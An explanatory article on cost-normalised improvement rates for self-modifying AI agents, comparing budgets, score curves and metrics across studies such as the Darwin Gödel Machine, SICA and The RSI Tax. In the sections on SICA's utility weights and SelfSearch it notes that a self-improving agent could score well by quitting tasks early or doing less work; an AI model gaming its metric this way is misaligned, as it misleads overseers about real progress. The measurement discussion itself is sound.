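# Cost-normalised improvement rates for self-improving AI systems, and comparing generations under fixed budgets

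## Self-modifying AI systems and the two costs of improving them

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes parts of itself, which may be its code, its written instructions or the training of the model inside it. It tests each result on a set of tasks and bases its next changes on the versions it keeps. Developers usually report its progress as a rising score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with automatic marking. The score can rise because the system has become better at the tasks, but also because it spends more on each task, because its developers tried so many versions that one scored well by luck, or because model prices fell and the same dollar limit pays for more work. A cost-normalised improvement rate, which is the gain in score divided by the cost of obtaining it, is an attempt to separate these causes. It means little unless it is reported with the score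 scale, the unit of cost and the baseline.

### Models, tokens and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. Its input and output are made up of tokens, fragments about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The output is partly random, so asking the same question twice can produce one right answer and one wrong one.

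Many developers send text to a provider's model through an API, an interface between programs, instead of running the model themselves. They pay by the token, usually at a higher price for output than for input. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 prices as $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 23 cents. A coding agent, in which the model works through a programming task by running commands and reading the results, might need 25 such calls to fix one bug, for a total of $5.75.

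The harness is the code that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model instructions and tools (a command line, a file editor), carries information from one call to the next, and controls when the agent tries again and when it stops. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the "scaffold" and sorts self-improving agents by whether the change is made to the model's weights or to the scaffold. According to the paper, changes to the weights are slower but last longer, while changes to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo. Scaffold changes are also easier to follow, because each one is an edit to a program people can read.

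### Once through the loop

The improver is the part of the system that proposes and selects changes. It takes an existing version and writes a modified one, which then attempts a set of test tasks. If the modified version does well enough, the system keeps it as a new generation, and otherwise discards it. In the simplest arrangement, the modified version has to beat the incumbent, the best-scoring version so far.

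*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate self-modifying system. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results instead. It begins with a deliberately simple coding agent: a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views or overwrites files only in full. The agent can edit its own Python code, including its tools, its prompts and the order in which it does things.

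In each turn of the loop on the SWE-bench benchmark, the system picks a parent from its stock of earlier versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a software ticket. The parent then carries out the ticket on its own code to produce a child. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two so far attempts another 140.

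The stock of earlier versions, the archive, is where the design departs from incumbent-and-challenger. Every child that runs and can still edit code goes in, including children that score worse than their parents. A version with benchmark score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children becomes the next parent with a probability proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favours versions with high scores, and the second favours versions with few working children. A version that solves 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. A childless version that solves only 20% gets about 0.05, so it is about half as likely to be chosen. Branching from weaker versions seems to have helped. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored below its parent, and a variant of the system that always branched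 from the current best reached only 39.7%, against 50.0% for the full system. The system cannot edit the selection rule, so that part of the improver remains as humans designed it.

The score reached 50.0% after 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures were obtained in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and they no longer show what coding agents can do. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%). The search had probably selected an agent that suited those 50 tasks or got lucky on them.

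Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single SWE-bench run costs about $22,000 and takes about two weeks. Their appendix also lists the cost of testing one version once, which is $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. They attribute the difference to task complexity, but the model also changed, so the two figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

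Testing probably accounted for most of the $22,000. About half of the children (51.3%) could still edit code. If about 41 of the 80 went through the 60-task test at $350 each, testing them cost over $14,000, not counting the larger tests or the cost of writing the changes. This is a rough estimate based on published estimates, and individual versions differ in price. It is consistent, however, with a finding about time. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that testing candidate changes was the main bottleneck in earlier systems of this type. Its method uses a language model to compare candidate changes in pairs and runs the full tests only on the most promising ones.

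### Cheap to run, expensive to find

The $350 falls under the evaluation budget, which is what one version may use while working through the test tasks. The $22,000 falls under the improvement budget, which is what the whole search may use to produce, test and choose new versions. The two budgets are easy to confuse because every test during the search counts towards both.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the cost of running an agent and the cost of searching for a better one. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks at 50 cents per task. An improver writes and tests 100 variants at $35 each, for a total of $3,500, and 99 of them are useless. The other variant finds the relevant file without reading the entire project, and it solves 48% of its tasks at 20 cents per task. Someone with 1,000 tasks to do would save $300 on running costs after spending $3,500 on the search.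 The savings on running costs alone would cover the search only after about 11,700 tasks.

Now suppose that a different improver spends $35 and succeeds with its first variant, which attempts each task three times and keeps the attempt that passes the tests. This version also solves 48% of tasks, at $1.50 per task. It looks a hundred times better than the careful version per dollar of improvement budget, but it is more than seven times worse per dollar of evaluation budget. Beyond about 2,700 tasks, it costs more overall.

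Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the two costs fixed and variable. They tuned a question-answering agent for low token use as well as accuracy. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The tuning cost a few dollars, and they calculate that it paid for itself after 1,350 questions.

More recent work shows that the two costs can move in either direction. *AGL-SKILL* (2026), in which coding agents optimise other agents, lists the cost of optimising separately from the cost of running the result. The running cost fell to almost nothing on one of its five benchmarks and by about a third on another. On the other three, the optimised agents cost more to run than the originals, although the optimiser was instructed to keep any increase minimal. Running costs can also differ widely between methods that start from the same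 code. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an unrestricted rewrite of a small harness used 451,600 tokens per task, while a method that changed the harness one module at a time and put each change through a gate used 46,700. The second method also raised accuracy on held-out tasks (tasks not used in the search) from the original harness's 5.0% to 40.0%.

A single search can also serve several evaluation budgets. *HarnessPro* (2026) describes a search that produces a light, a medium and a heavy harness for users with different budgets per task. Some designs don't separate the search budget from the evaluation budget. The agent in *BOXBOX* (2026) has one budget for a long programming job and decides while working how much of it to use for revising its own harness, so the final score already reflects the cost of the improvement.

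The Darwin Gödel Machine is expensive in both respects. Its best SWE-bench agent makes up to three attempts at a task, runs the project's existing tests on each usable attempt, and asks a model to break ties. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run than the original, but also that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. The 30-point gain may therefore have come partly from better tools and partly from more attempts.

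### Accuracy bought with repeated calls

That ambiguity is why researchers began to include cost when evaluating agents. By early 2024, developers had claimed record scores for a number of elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and credited techniques such as planning, reflection and debugging. Kapoor and colleagues reran several of these agents five times each and recorded what they cost. They also ran some simple baselines that barely count as agents. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, whenever its code fails the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the output.

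| Method, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved | Cost for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best of the elaborate agents, LDB, was no more accurate than warming and cost over twice as much. LATS, which searches through a tree of alternative solutions, cost more than 50 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Kapoor and colleagues allow that techniques such as reflection and debugging may still help on harder problems. But these results weaken the inference from a high score to a good method, because anyone can raise a score by retrying. There may be no natural ceiling to these gains. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose score rose from almost 0% with a single attempt to over 15%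 with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

Repeated attempts help only when failures are partly random and there is some way to recognise a success. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, three attempts per task more than doubled the token cost without improving accuracy, because the original harness overflowed the model's context (the text it can take in at once) in the same way every time. The general advice to report accuracy and cost together also rests on less evidence than its popularity suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats it and bases it on the Kapoor re-evaluation alone. The same work warns that "one run" can mean a single model response, a complete attempt by an agent, or a tree of dozens of calls. Two scores reported as "from one run" may therefore have very different costs.

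The Darwin Gödel Machine paper does not include the obvious check of giving the original agent three attempts per task as well. The baselines it does include raise a similar problem with the budget for the improvement process. When Zhang and colleagues froze the improver, so that the original agent wrote every modification, the best score on SWE-bench was 39.0% instead of 50.0%, and they conclude that self-improvement matters. But the run with the frozen improver cost about $10,000, less than half the full system's cost. They reply that a method which keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls, and the frozen version's gains did taper off early. It may well have stalled for good, but nobody knows what it would have found with another $12,000.

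Some later systems settle part of this in advance. AIDE², the subject of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), gives every version the same fixed budget on each task. This equalises spending per task but doesn't account for how many versions the search went through to find the winner. It also doesn't establish whether a later version is better at making improvements. Testing that requires a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver each work on the same starting system with the same budget. A fair comparison between generations therefore requires first deciding what must be equal between them.

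## Turning scores and spending into a rate of improvement

Comparing two versions of an agent requires deciding how much each may spend. Most agents score higher when they may spend more, so one benchmark result is only one point on a curve. The score curve, $s(x)$, gives the score an agent reaches when it may spend $x$ dollars, tokens or hours on a set of tasks. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a taxonomy of the numbers that evaluators extract from such curves. METR mostly refrains from recommending one number over another, and a small example shows why, since which of two versions looks better can depend on the number used.

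### Two curves that cross

Take two generations of a hypothetical agent, with $x$ in dollars:

$$s_{\text{old}}(x) = 40 + 10\log_{10}x \qquad\qquad s_{\text{new}}(x) = 25 + 20\log_{10}x$$

Each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to the older version's score and 20 points to the newer version's. Many published results are roughly log-linear like this, though only over a limited range. If this trend continued, the newer version would pass 100 points at about $5,600.

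The usual summary is the score $s(\bar{x})$ at a fixed budget $\bar{x}$. The older version leads 50 to 45 at $10, but the newer one leads 65 to 60 at $100. The curves cross at about $32, so a developer who tests only below that budget would reject the newer version. METR considers this summary good enough when scores level off at a low budget. Some evaluators therefore raise the budget until more spending stops helping and report the score at that plateau, but not every curve has one. Others cap the budget because, with more money, every agent would solve nearly everything and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

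The alternative is to fix the score and ask for the price. Spending at fixed score is the smallest budget that reaches a target $\bar{s}$:

$$s^{-1}(\bar{s}) = \inf\{x : s(x) \ge \bar{s}\}$$

Reaching a score of 60 costs $100 with the older version and about $56 with the newer, a saving of 44%. The change in cost depends on the target score. For a score of 50 the newer version costs 78% more, and for a score of 70 it costs 82% less. If each generation did the same work at a constant fraction of the old price, a single percentage would describe the change at every score. METR sees some reason to doubt that models improve in this way, because new ones seem to gain disproportionately at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price.

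The marginal return, $s'(x)$, is the slope of the score curve, or the number of points the next dollar adds. On a log-linear curve $a + b\log_{10}x$ it equals $b/(x\ln 10)$, so the next dollar adds 0.43 points to the older version's score at $10 and only 0.04 at $100. The newer version gains twice as much from the next dollar at every budget, even where it scores lower than the older one. A steep slope is a reason to spend more on a version, but it doesn't make that version better at the present budget.

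Elasticity is the percentage change in score that comes from 1% more spending:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \frac{d\ln s}{d\ln x} = \frac{x\,s'(x)}{s(x)}$$

At $100, the elasticity is 0.07 for the older version and 0.13 for the newer. Elasticity summarises a power-law curve well because it is the same at every budget. On a log-linear curve, it falls as the score rises. It also depends on where zero is on the score scale, so subtracting a random guesser's score from both versions' scores would change both elasticities.

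The last summary in this group puts a price on points. A utility function $U(s,x)$ states how much a user values a score $s$ that cost $x$. The cost-adjusted score $\hat{s}$ is the score that would be worth just as much, if it came free, as using the agent at its best budget:

$$U(\hat{s},0) = \max_{x\ge 0}\,U(s(x),x)$$

The simplest choice is $U = s - \lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is the number of points the user would give up to save a dollar. The user then keeps spending until the next dollar buys fewer than $\lambda$ points. If a point is worth $10 ($\lambda = 0.1$), the best budget is $43 for the older version and $87 for the newer. The newer version then has the higher $U$, at 55.1 compared with 52.0. If a point is worth only $2, the older version has the higher $U$, at 45.0 compared with 41.1, and the ranking changes at roughly $5 a point.

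| Summary | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 50 | 45 |
| Score at $100 | 60 | 65 |
| Spending for a score of 50 | $10 | $18 |
| Spending for a score of 60 | $100 | $56 |
| Spending for a score of 70 | $1,000 | $178 |
| Marginal return at $100 (points per dollar) | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Elasticity at $100 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Cost-adjusted score, a point worth $10 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
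| Cost-adjusted score, a point worth $2 | 45.0 | 41.1 |

All this assumes that someone has the curves, and drawing them takes care. An evaluator can read off intermediate scores during one long run, or start a fresh run at each budget. METR points out that the two methods agree only if the agent behaves the same whatever lies ahead, and an agent that expects to work for a week may well plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. METR would ideally tell the agent its budget and the scoring rule, and would count every cost in $x$, including the experiments an agent runs along the way. (The taxonomy also has a set of measures that compare agents with people, among them the expenditure horizon.)

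### Fixed cost, fixed target and the price of one success

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms, which search for the input that gives a function its best value, argued about this choice long before it arose for language models. They call the first approach fixed-cost or fixed-budget and the second fixed-target. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for such comparisons, strongly favours fixed targets because spending has a true zero and equal steps, so "seven times faster" means something outside the benchmark. Scores seldom have these properties. Nobody can say in advance how much harder it is to go from 60 to 65 than from 55 to 60. On this argument, "$56 instead of $100" is a more informative result than "five points better".

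The main problem with fixed targets, according to *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017), is that some runs never reach them, while a fixed-cost test always produces a number. This problem is more serious for self-modifying systems than in numerical optimisation, because the most interesting result such a system could produce is a version that does something its ancestor could not do on any budget. The ancestor's cost of reaching that target is then undefined, and so is the saving.

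*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes two ways to account for failed runs. A penalised average counts each failed run as, say, ten times the maximum budget. The Expected Running Time divides the total budget used by all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. This estimates how long a user would have to wait if they restarted the algorithm until it succeeded.

Cost-of-pass applies almost the same idea to language models. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a model $m$ and a problem $p$ as

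$$v(m,p) = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

where $C_m(p)$ is the expected cost of one attempt and $R_m(p)$ is the chance that the attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, a user needs $1/R$ of them on average before the first success, so $v$ is the expected price of one correct answer. Suppose an agent solves a problem 40% of the time at 50 cents an attempt. Its cost-of-pass is $1.25. A rewrite that succeeds 48% of the time at 20 cents lowers it to 42 cents, and a rewrite that gets the same 48% for $1.50 raises it to $3.13, although both rewrites gained eight points.

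*Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the measure to whole agent systems, which it suits less well than single questions. If an agent always solves the same 40% of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, dividing average cost by average success gives $1.25, but retrying will never solve the other 60%. Erol and colleagues avoid this by computing $v$ separately for each problem, so a problem the model never solves has an infinite cost. To keep their averages finite, they add a human expert at an estimated wage as a fallback, and they call the cost of the cheapest available option, model or human, the frontier cost-of-pass.

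In their results for models from 2024 and early 2025, the answer depended heavily on the task. With the expert as fallback, adding two-digit numbers cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, o1 lowered the expected cost to $2.85 per problem, compared with $15.33 for Llama-3.1-8B. Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting and self-refinement, two common ways of using extra calls to improve accuracy, rarely helped enough to justify their added cost.

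### The rate, and which cost goes under the line

For an older version A and a newer version B, the improvement rate is

$$r = \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta c} = \frac{s_B - s_A}{c_B - c_A}$$

The formula does not specify what $c$ is. If it is the cost of running each version, the ratio can mix the gain from the newer version with the gain from a larger budget. Moving from the older version at $10 to the newer one at $100 adds 15 points for an extra $90, or 0.17 points per dollar, but running the older version at $100 would have added 10 of those points. To isolate the newer version's contribution, we have to give both versions the same budget. At $100 each, the newer version scores 5 points higher, but the difference in cost is zero, so the rate is undefined.

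The sign of the rate doesn't show whether a system improved either. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that edits its own code. Its last version solved 51% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 17%, while the average cost per problem across all its benchmarks fell from $1.91 to $1.70. Dividing the change in score by the change in cost gives about −160 points per dollar, even though the last version was both better and cheaper. The rate would have been positive if that version had been cheaper but worse.

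Some researchers avoid the ratio. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports the percentage drop in an agent's average running cost per task. An agent can also lower this average by giving up early, so a second figure covers only the tasks that both the original and the new agent solve. Neither figure includes the cost of the search.

With the cost of finding a version under the line, the arithmetic is better behaved. The starting version needed no search, so the denominator is the whole amount $C$ that the search used:

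$$r_{\text{find}}(x) = \frac{s_B(x) - s_A(x)}{C}$$

This is the most natural form of the cost-normalised improvement rate, but it still depends on $x$. Suppose the search that produced the newer version cost $1,000. Testing both versions at $100 gives a rate of 5 points per $1,000, while testing them at $10 gives −5 and at $1,000 gives 15. The rate should therefore be reported with both the evaluation budget and the improvement budget, but papers often give only one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two budgets in its definitions.

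The rate also depends on how long the search runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's full run on SWE-bench works out at 1.4 points per $1,000. The cheaper run with a frozen improver works out at 1.9, although its final score was lower. Searches tend to find the easy gains first, so the average rate usually falls as a search continues, even while it is still finding improvements that a shorter search would have missed.

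Users who care about both costs can add each task's running cost to its share of the search cost, which gives $x + C/N$ per task for a version that serves $N$ tasks. *Skill∞* (2026) does this accounting in tokens for a system that writes reusable instructions, or skills, for other agents and also improves its own method of writing them. Improving the method used about as many tokens as eleven ordinary skill optimisations. This added less than 15% to the number of tokens used per skill when spread over the 83 skills the improved method then optimised, but would have doubled that number if spread over only eleven.

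### Rival definitions

The literature on self-improving agents seems to have no agreed definition of an improvement rate. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) recommends reporting Cost-per-Gain, the inverse of gain per unit cost. It also finds that papers often omit cost or define it inconsistently, and concludes that a like-for-like comparison isn't yet feasible. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) divides the tokens used in a single round by that round's gain, and marks the result "N/A" when there was no gain. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses imp@k, which counts attempted modifications instead of money, and *RSIGym* (2026) reports an "RSI-Index" for runs with a $500 allowance.

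*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) subtracts instead of dividing. Its objective is the expected value of

$$\text{gain} - \lambda\,\text{cost} - \mu\,\text{regression} - \nu\,\text{evaluator gap}$$

Regression here means the loss of abilities the system had before, and the evaluator gap is the difference between the signal that guided the search and the result on a sealed test. Subtraction avoids the problems of zero denominators and reversed signs, but it requires somebody to choose three weights.

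*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) defines "plasticity", the closest measure to the plain ratio, as the gain in held-out score per $1,000 of learning cost. In the paper's main experiments, models with frozen weights played chess and small-board versions of Go and Hex. After each round of training games, the model studied its results and revised a collection of tools, strategies and notes, which the next copy inherited. The learning cost covers the training games and the revisions, including revisions that failed the automatic checks. The scores came from held-out games, and the models never saw those games or their results while revising.

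If the score levels off while the spending continues, this ratio sinks for no interesting reason. Singh and colleagues therefore fit an S-shaped curve to the scores,

$$\hat{S}(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h}$$

where $S_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the total rise, $C_{50}$ the cost at which half of the rise has happened and $h$ the steepness. They stop the clock at $C^*$, the cost of the first checkpoint where the fitted curve has made 90% of its rise, and report

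$$P^{\text{sat}} = \frac{\hat{S}(C^*) - S_0}{C^*}$$

A fitted 90% rise of less than 10 points counts as zero. Averaged over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, at 298 points per $1,000. Opus 5 came second with 233, and the rates of Fable 5 (57) and Opus 4.8 (14), two other Claude models, were much lower. Sol's high rate means that it made most of its gains for a fairly small sum. The rates don't predict what $1,000 would buy, because the score scale ends at 100.

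Fable 5 reached the highest fitted score despite its low rate, so buyers would choose different models depending on whether they wanted the strongest player or the fastest learner. Sol's rate of improvement did not hold in a different kind of game, the long dungeon-exploration game NetHack, where its average score fell from about 570 to about 420 over 40 rounds. Singh and colleagues say that the rates depend on provider prices, the fitted curve, the length of the run and how much room the starting score left for improvement, and they recommend publishing the full learning curves alongside the rates.

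### SICA's weights

SICA needs a single number for a practical reason. In each of its 15 iterations, the best version so far acts as the improver and writes the next version, so the system must decide which version is best. Robeyns and colleagues use a utility function with fixed weights:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{t}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

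Here $p$ is the score on a problem, from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. After 300 seconds the system cancels the attempt and halves its utility.

Under these weights, an extra dollar per problem lowers utility as much as a drop of 5 percentage points in score, and an extra minute lowers it as much as a drop of 10. Since the cost term reaches its minimum at $10, an agent that costs $50 per problem is penalised no more than one that costs $10. An agent that quits every problem immediately, at no cost, gets a utility of 0.5, about the same as an agent that solves everything but needs $10 and nearly the full 300 seconds per problem.

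For comparison, SICA's original version has a utility of roughly 0.59 and its last version 0.68, calculated from the published averages on the assumption that the four benchmarks count equally and no attempt times out. More than half of the original version's utility came from its fairly low cost and short running time. This does not seem to have pushed the search towards agents that do less work, given how much the SWE-bench score rose. But a search with this utility function could select such an agent, and a different pair of weights would have changed how heavily the function penalised extra work.

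The function also leaves out the cost of finding each version, so it cannot measure the search's rate of improvement. The run cost about $7,000 in API fees. The best SWE-bench result, 53% at iteration 14, was 36 points above the start, or about 5 points per $1,000. That is nearly four times the figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the two are hard to compare because SICA used only 50 SWE-bench tasks, its $7,000 also paid for three other benchmarks, and it began with a much more elaborate agent. Its scores also varied widely between iterations. The SWE-bench scores at iterations 12, 13 and 14 were 44%, 27% and 53%, so stopping one iteration earlier would have left the latest version with a gain of 10 points instead of 36.

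### The area under the search curve

One way to depend less on the stopping point is to score the whole search. Optimisation researchers call this anytime behaviour: how good is the best solution so far, at every moment of the run? Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, turn it into a number for self-modifying systems, the area under the budget curve or AUBC. Let $F_t$ be the best score among the new versions that the search has tested by generation $t$. Over a budget of $B$ generations,

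$$\text{AUBC}(B) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=0}^{B-1}F_t, \qquad F_0 = 0$$

With a budget in tokens, an integral over cumulative token use $c$ replaces the sum:

$$\text{AUBC}_{\text{token}}(B) = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B F(c)\,dc$$

AUBC is the average height of the best-so-far line. Over 40 generations, a search that jumps to 40% at generation 10 and stays there has an AUBC of 0.30. One that jumps to 40% at generation 30 has 0.10, and one that jumps to 60% at generation 30 has 0.15. AUBC can therefore favour a quick search over one that ends with a better agent. It also measures level more than improvement, because the curve starts at zero rather than at the original agent's score.

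Xie and colleagues use AUBC to test the effect of adding a predictor to Hyperagents, a successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the improver can also rewrite itself. Before the system tests a modified agent, the predictor (a program that calls a language model) forecasts which tasks the agent will solve. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the improver can revise the modification once. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, over 40 generations and five runs per method, the median AUBC was 0.306 with the predictor and 0.210 without it.

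That is a lead of 46%, but forecasting and revising use tokens that a count of generations leaves out. Runs averaged 170 million tokens with the predictor and 49 million without it. *Benchmarking in Optimization* warned in 2020 that generations alone are a poor measure of effort, because the work inside a generation varies between methods. When Xie and colleagues limited both methods to 44.21 million tokens, the median for a full run without the predictor, the lead shrank to 10.9%.

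In a harder comparison, Xie and colleagues tested whether the forecast itself helps or only the revision does. They ran a version that revises every modification once without a forecast, and used its median of 145.79 million tokens per run as the common budget for four methods. If a run finished under budget, they carried its final score forward to the limit. The full method's median AUBC was 3.9% higher than that of revision without forecasts, 2.9% higher than that of a version whose predictor never learns, and 3.6% higher than that of a version that revises every modification with a forecast.

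Xie and colleagues take this as support for their method, but the intervals in their appendix are too wide for that. With AUBC multiplied by 100, the three differences are 1.21 (95% interval −6.32 to 4.79), 0.92 (−4.73 to 2.64) and 1.13 (−9.78 to 2.85). All three intervals include zero, as do those for the same comparisons over 40 generations. The five runs per method therefore don't show whether forecasts add anything to a second look.

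The marking scheme also affects the AUBC values. Each new version first attempts 10 tasks and goes on to the full set of 60 only if it solves at least four. Tasks it never attempts count as failures, so a version that solves three of the first ten scores 5%. In the median run, 45% of versions went on to the full set with the full method, compared with 5% with plain Hyperagents. Part of the difference in AUBC therefore reflects how often versions got to attempt the remaining tasks.

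On 166 held-out tasks, the median gain over the original agent was 13.25 percentage points for agents produced by the full method and 5.42 points for those produced by plain Hyperagents. Dividing these gains by the average token use of a run gives 0.08 points per million tokens for the full method and 0.11 for plain Hyperagents. Plain Hyperagents therefore has the higher ratio, although it does worse on AUBC at equal token budgets in the same runs. The token totals exclude tokens used to set up a run and to carry out the held-out tests.

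## Which costs belong in the calculation

Published cost figures are often incomplete, and leaving out a cost can reverse a comparison between two methods. A self-improving system has at least seven kinds of cost.

| Cost | What it covers | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Reading logs of failed tasks and writing a change | A system that analyses long logs before every change looks as cheap as one that guesses |
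| Rejected candidates | Writing and testing versions that the system then discards | The price of the winner replaces the price of finding it |
| Testing | Running candidates and the incumbent on tasks | Often, most of the bill disappears |
| Experiments | Training runs or simulations that the agent starts while it works | Trial and error looks free |
| Weight training | Processor time for changing the model | Retraining the model looks cheaper than editing the harness |
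| Human work | Writing tasks, checking tests, repairing failed runs | The system gets credit for what people did |
| Later use | Extra tokens on every task that the new version does | A heavier version looks like a pure gain |

Experiments and weight training use processor time, which a token count leaves out. If an improver uses $50 of tokens and $400 of processor time to retrain its model, and the score rises by 9 points, the rate is 20 points per $1,000. Counting only the tokens would give 180. Experiments have their own cost in METR's runs on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, and RSIGym bills its research agent separately.

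Human work is harder to price. In *SkillMOO*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched for better skills for a coding agent on 16 software tasks. Each task came with only about 3 to 10 automatic tests, so they had a model write more, until every task had at least 40, and checked each new test by hand. At a minute each, those roughly 500 to 600 checks would take at least eight hours. At almost any wage, that costs more than the search itself, which used about $60 in model fees on the 12 tasks with any successes. The reported search costs cover only model fees, although the search depended on these tests to tell good skills from bad ones.

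Later use matters most for agents that carry memories or skills from task to task, because building and reading them takes tokens every time. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, compared three such methods with a plain web-browsing agent that could take 15 steps per task instead of 10. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash solved 44.8% of tasks at about 74,000 tokens each. The most accurate of the three methods solved 41.0% at about 107,000. The plain agent also had the highest average success rate with the other two models. The extra steps may not explain the whole difference, because Hajimiri and colleagues also removed duplicated text from the web pages the plain agent read.

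### The RSI Tax study

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, count the tokens for improving an agent and the tokens for using it together. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and the tax is everything an agent uses on improving itself instead of doing tasks:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{RSI}} = \frac{N_{\text{RSI}}}{N_{\text{task}}}$$

$N_{\text{task}}$ counts the tokens used to work on tasks, including reading any notes or skills. $N_{\text{RSI}}$ counts the tokens used to produce and test updates, whether or not the agent adopts them. At a tax rate $\rho_{\text{RSI}}$ of 100%, half of all tokens go to self-improvement. The study uses models with frozen weights, so there is no weight training to count, and it doesn't include the cost of human work.

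The agents work through a stream of tasks in a fixed order. The experimenters record each result before an agent may learn from it, so a later improvement can't raise an earlier score. One stream consists of seven chains of 15 successive tasks in the same software repository (105 tasks in total), and the agent loses what it has learned at the end of each chain. The other consists of 89 unrelated command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the agent keeps what it has learned throughout. Each method ran on both streams with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

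Of the six methods, Static never changes the original agent. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from finished tasks and retrieves them for later ones. EvoSkill searches for better skills, and Meta-Harness searches for better harness code. RRSI also changes the harness but discourages edits that suit only one benchmark.

The sixth method is deliberately simple. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from the ones it failed and rewrites a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. It sees the new note during later tasks, with no testing beforehand.

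| Method | DeepSeek, repository | Luna, repository | DeepSeek, terminal | Luna, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8%, 488M | 38.1%, 180M | 69.7%, 186M | 66.3%, 79M |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521M | 37.1%, 191M | 69.7%, 199M | 67.4%, 85M |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977M | 40.0%, 496M | 77.5%, 763M | 65.2%, 318M |
| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167M | 40.0%, 612M | 71.9%, 899M | 68.5%, 359M |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093M | 39.0%, 574M | 74.2%, 606M | 61.8%, 454M |
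| Note | 48.6%, 493M | 41.0%, 157M | 78.7%, 215M | 68.5%, 87M |

Each cell gives accuracy (the share of tasks solved) and total tokens. The note has the highest accuracy in three settings and ties with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average, it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. Compared with the unchanged agent, it scored 4.7 points higher on average and used 3.6% more tokens.

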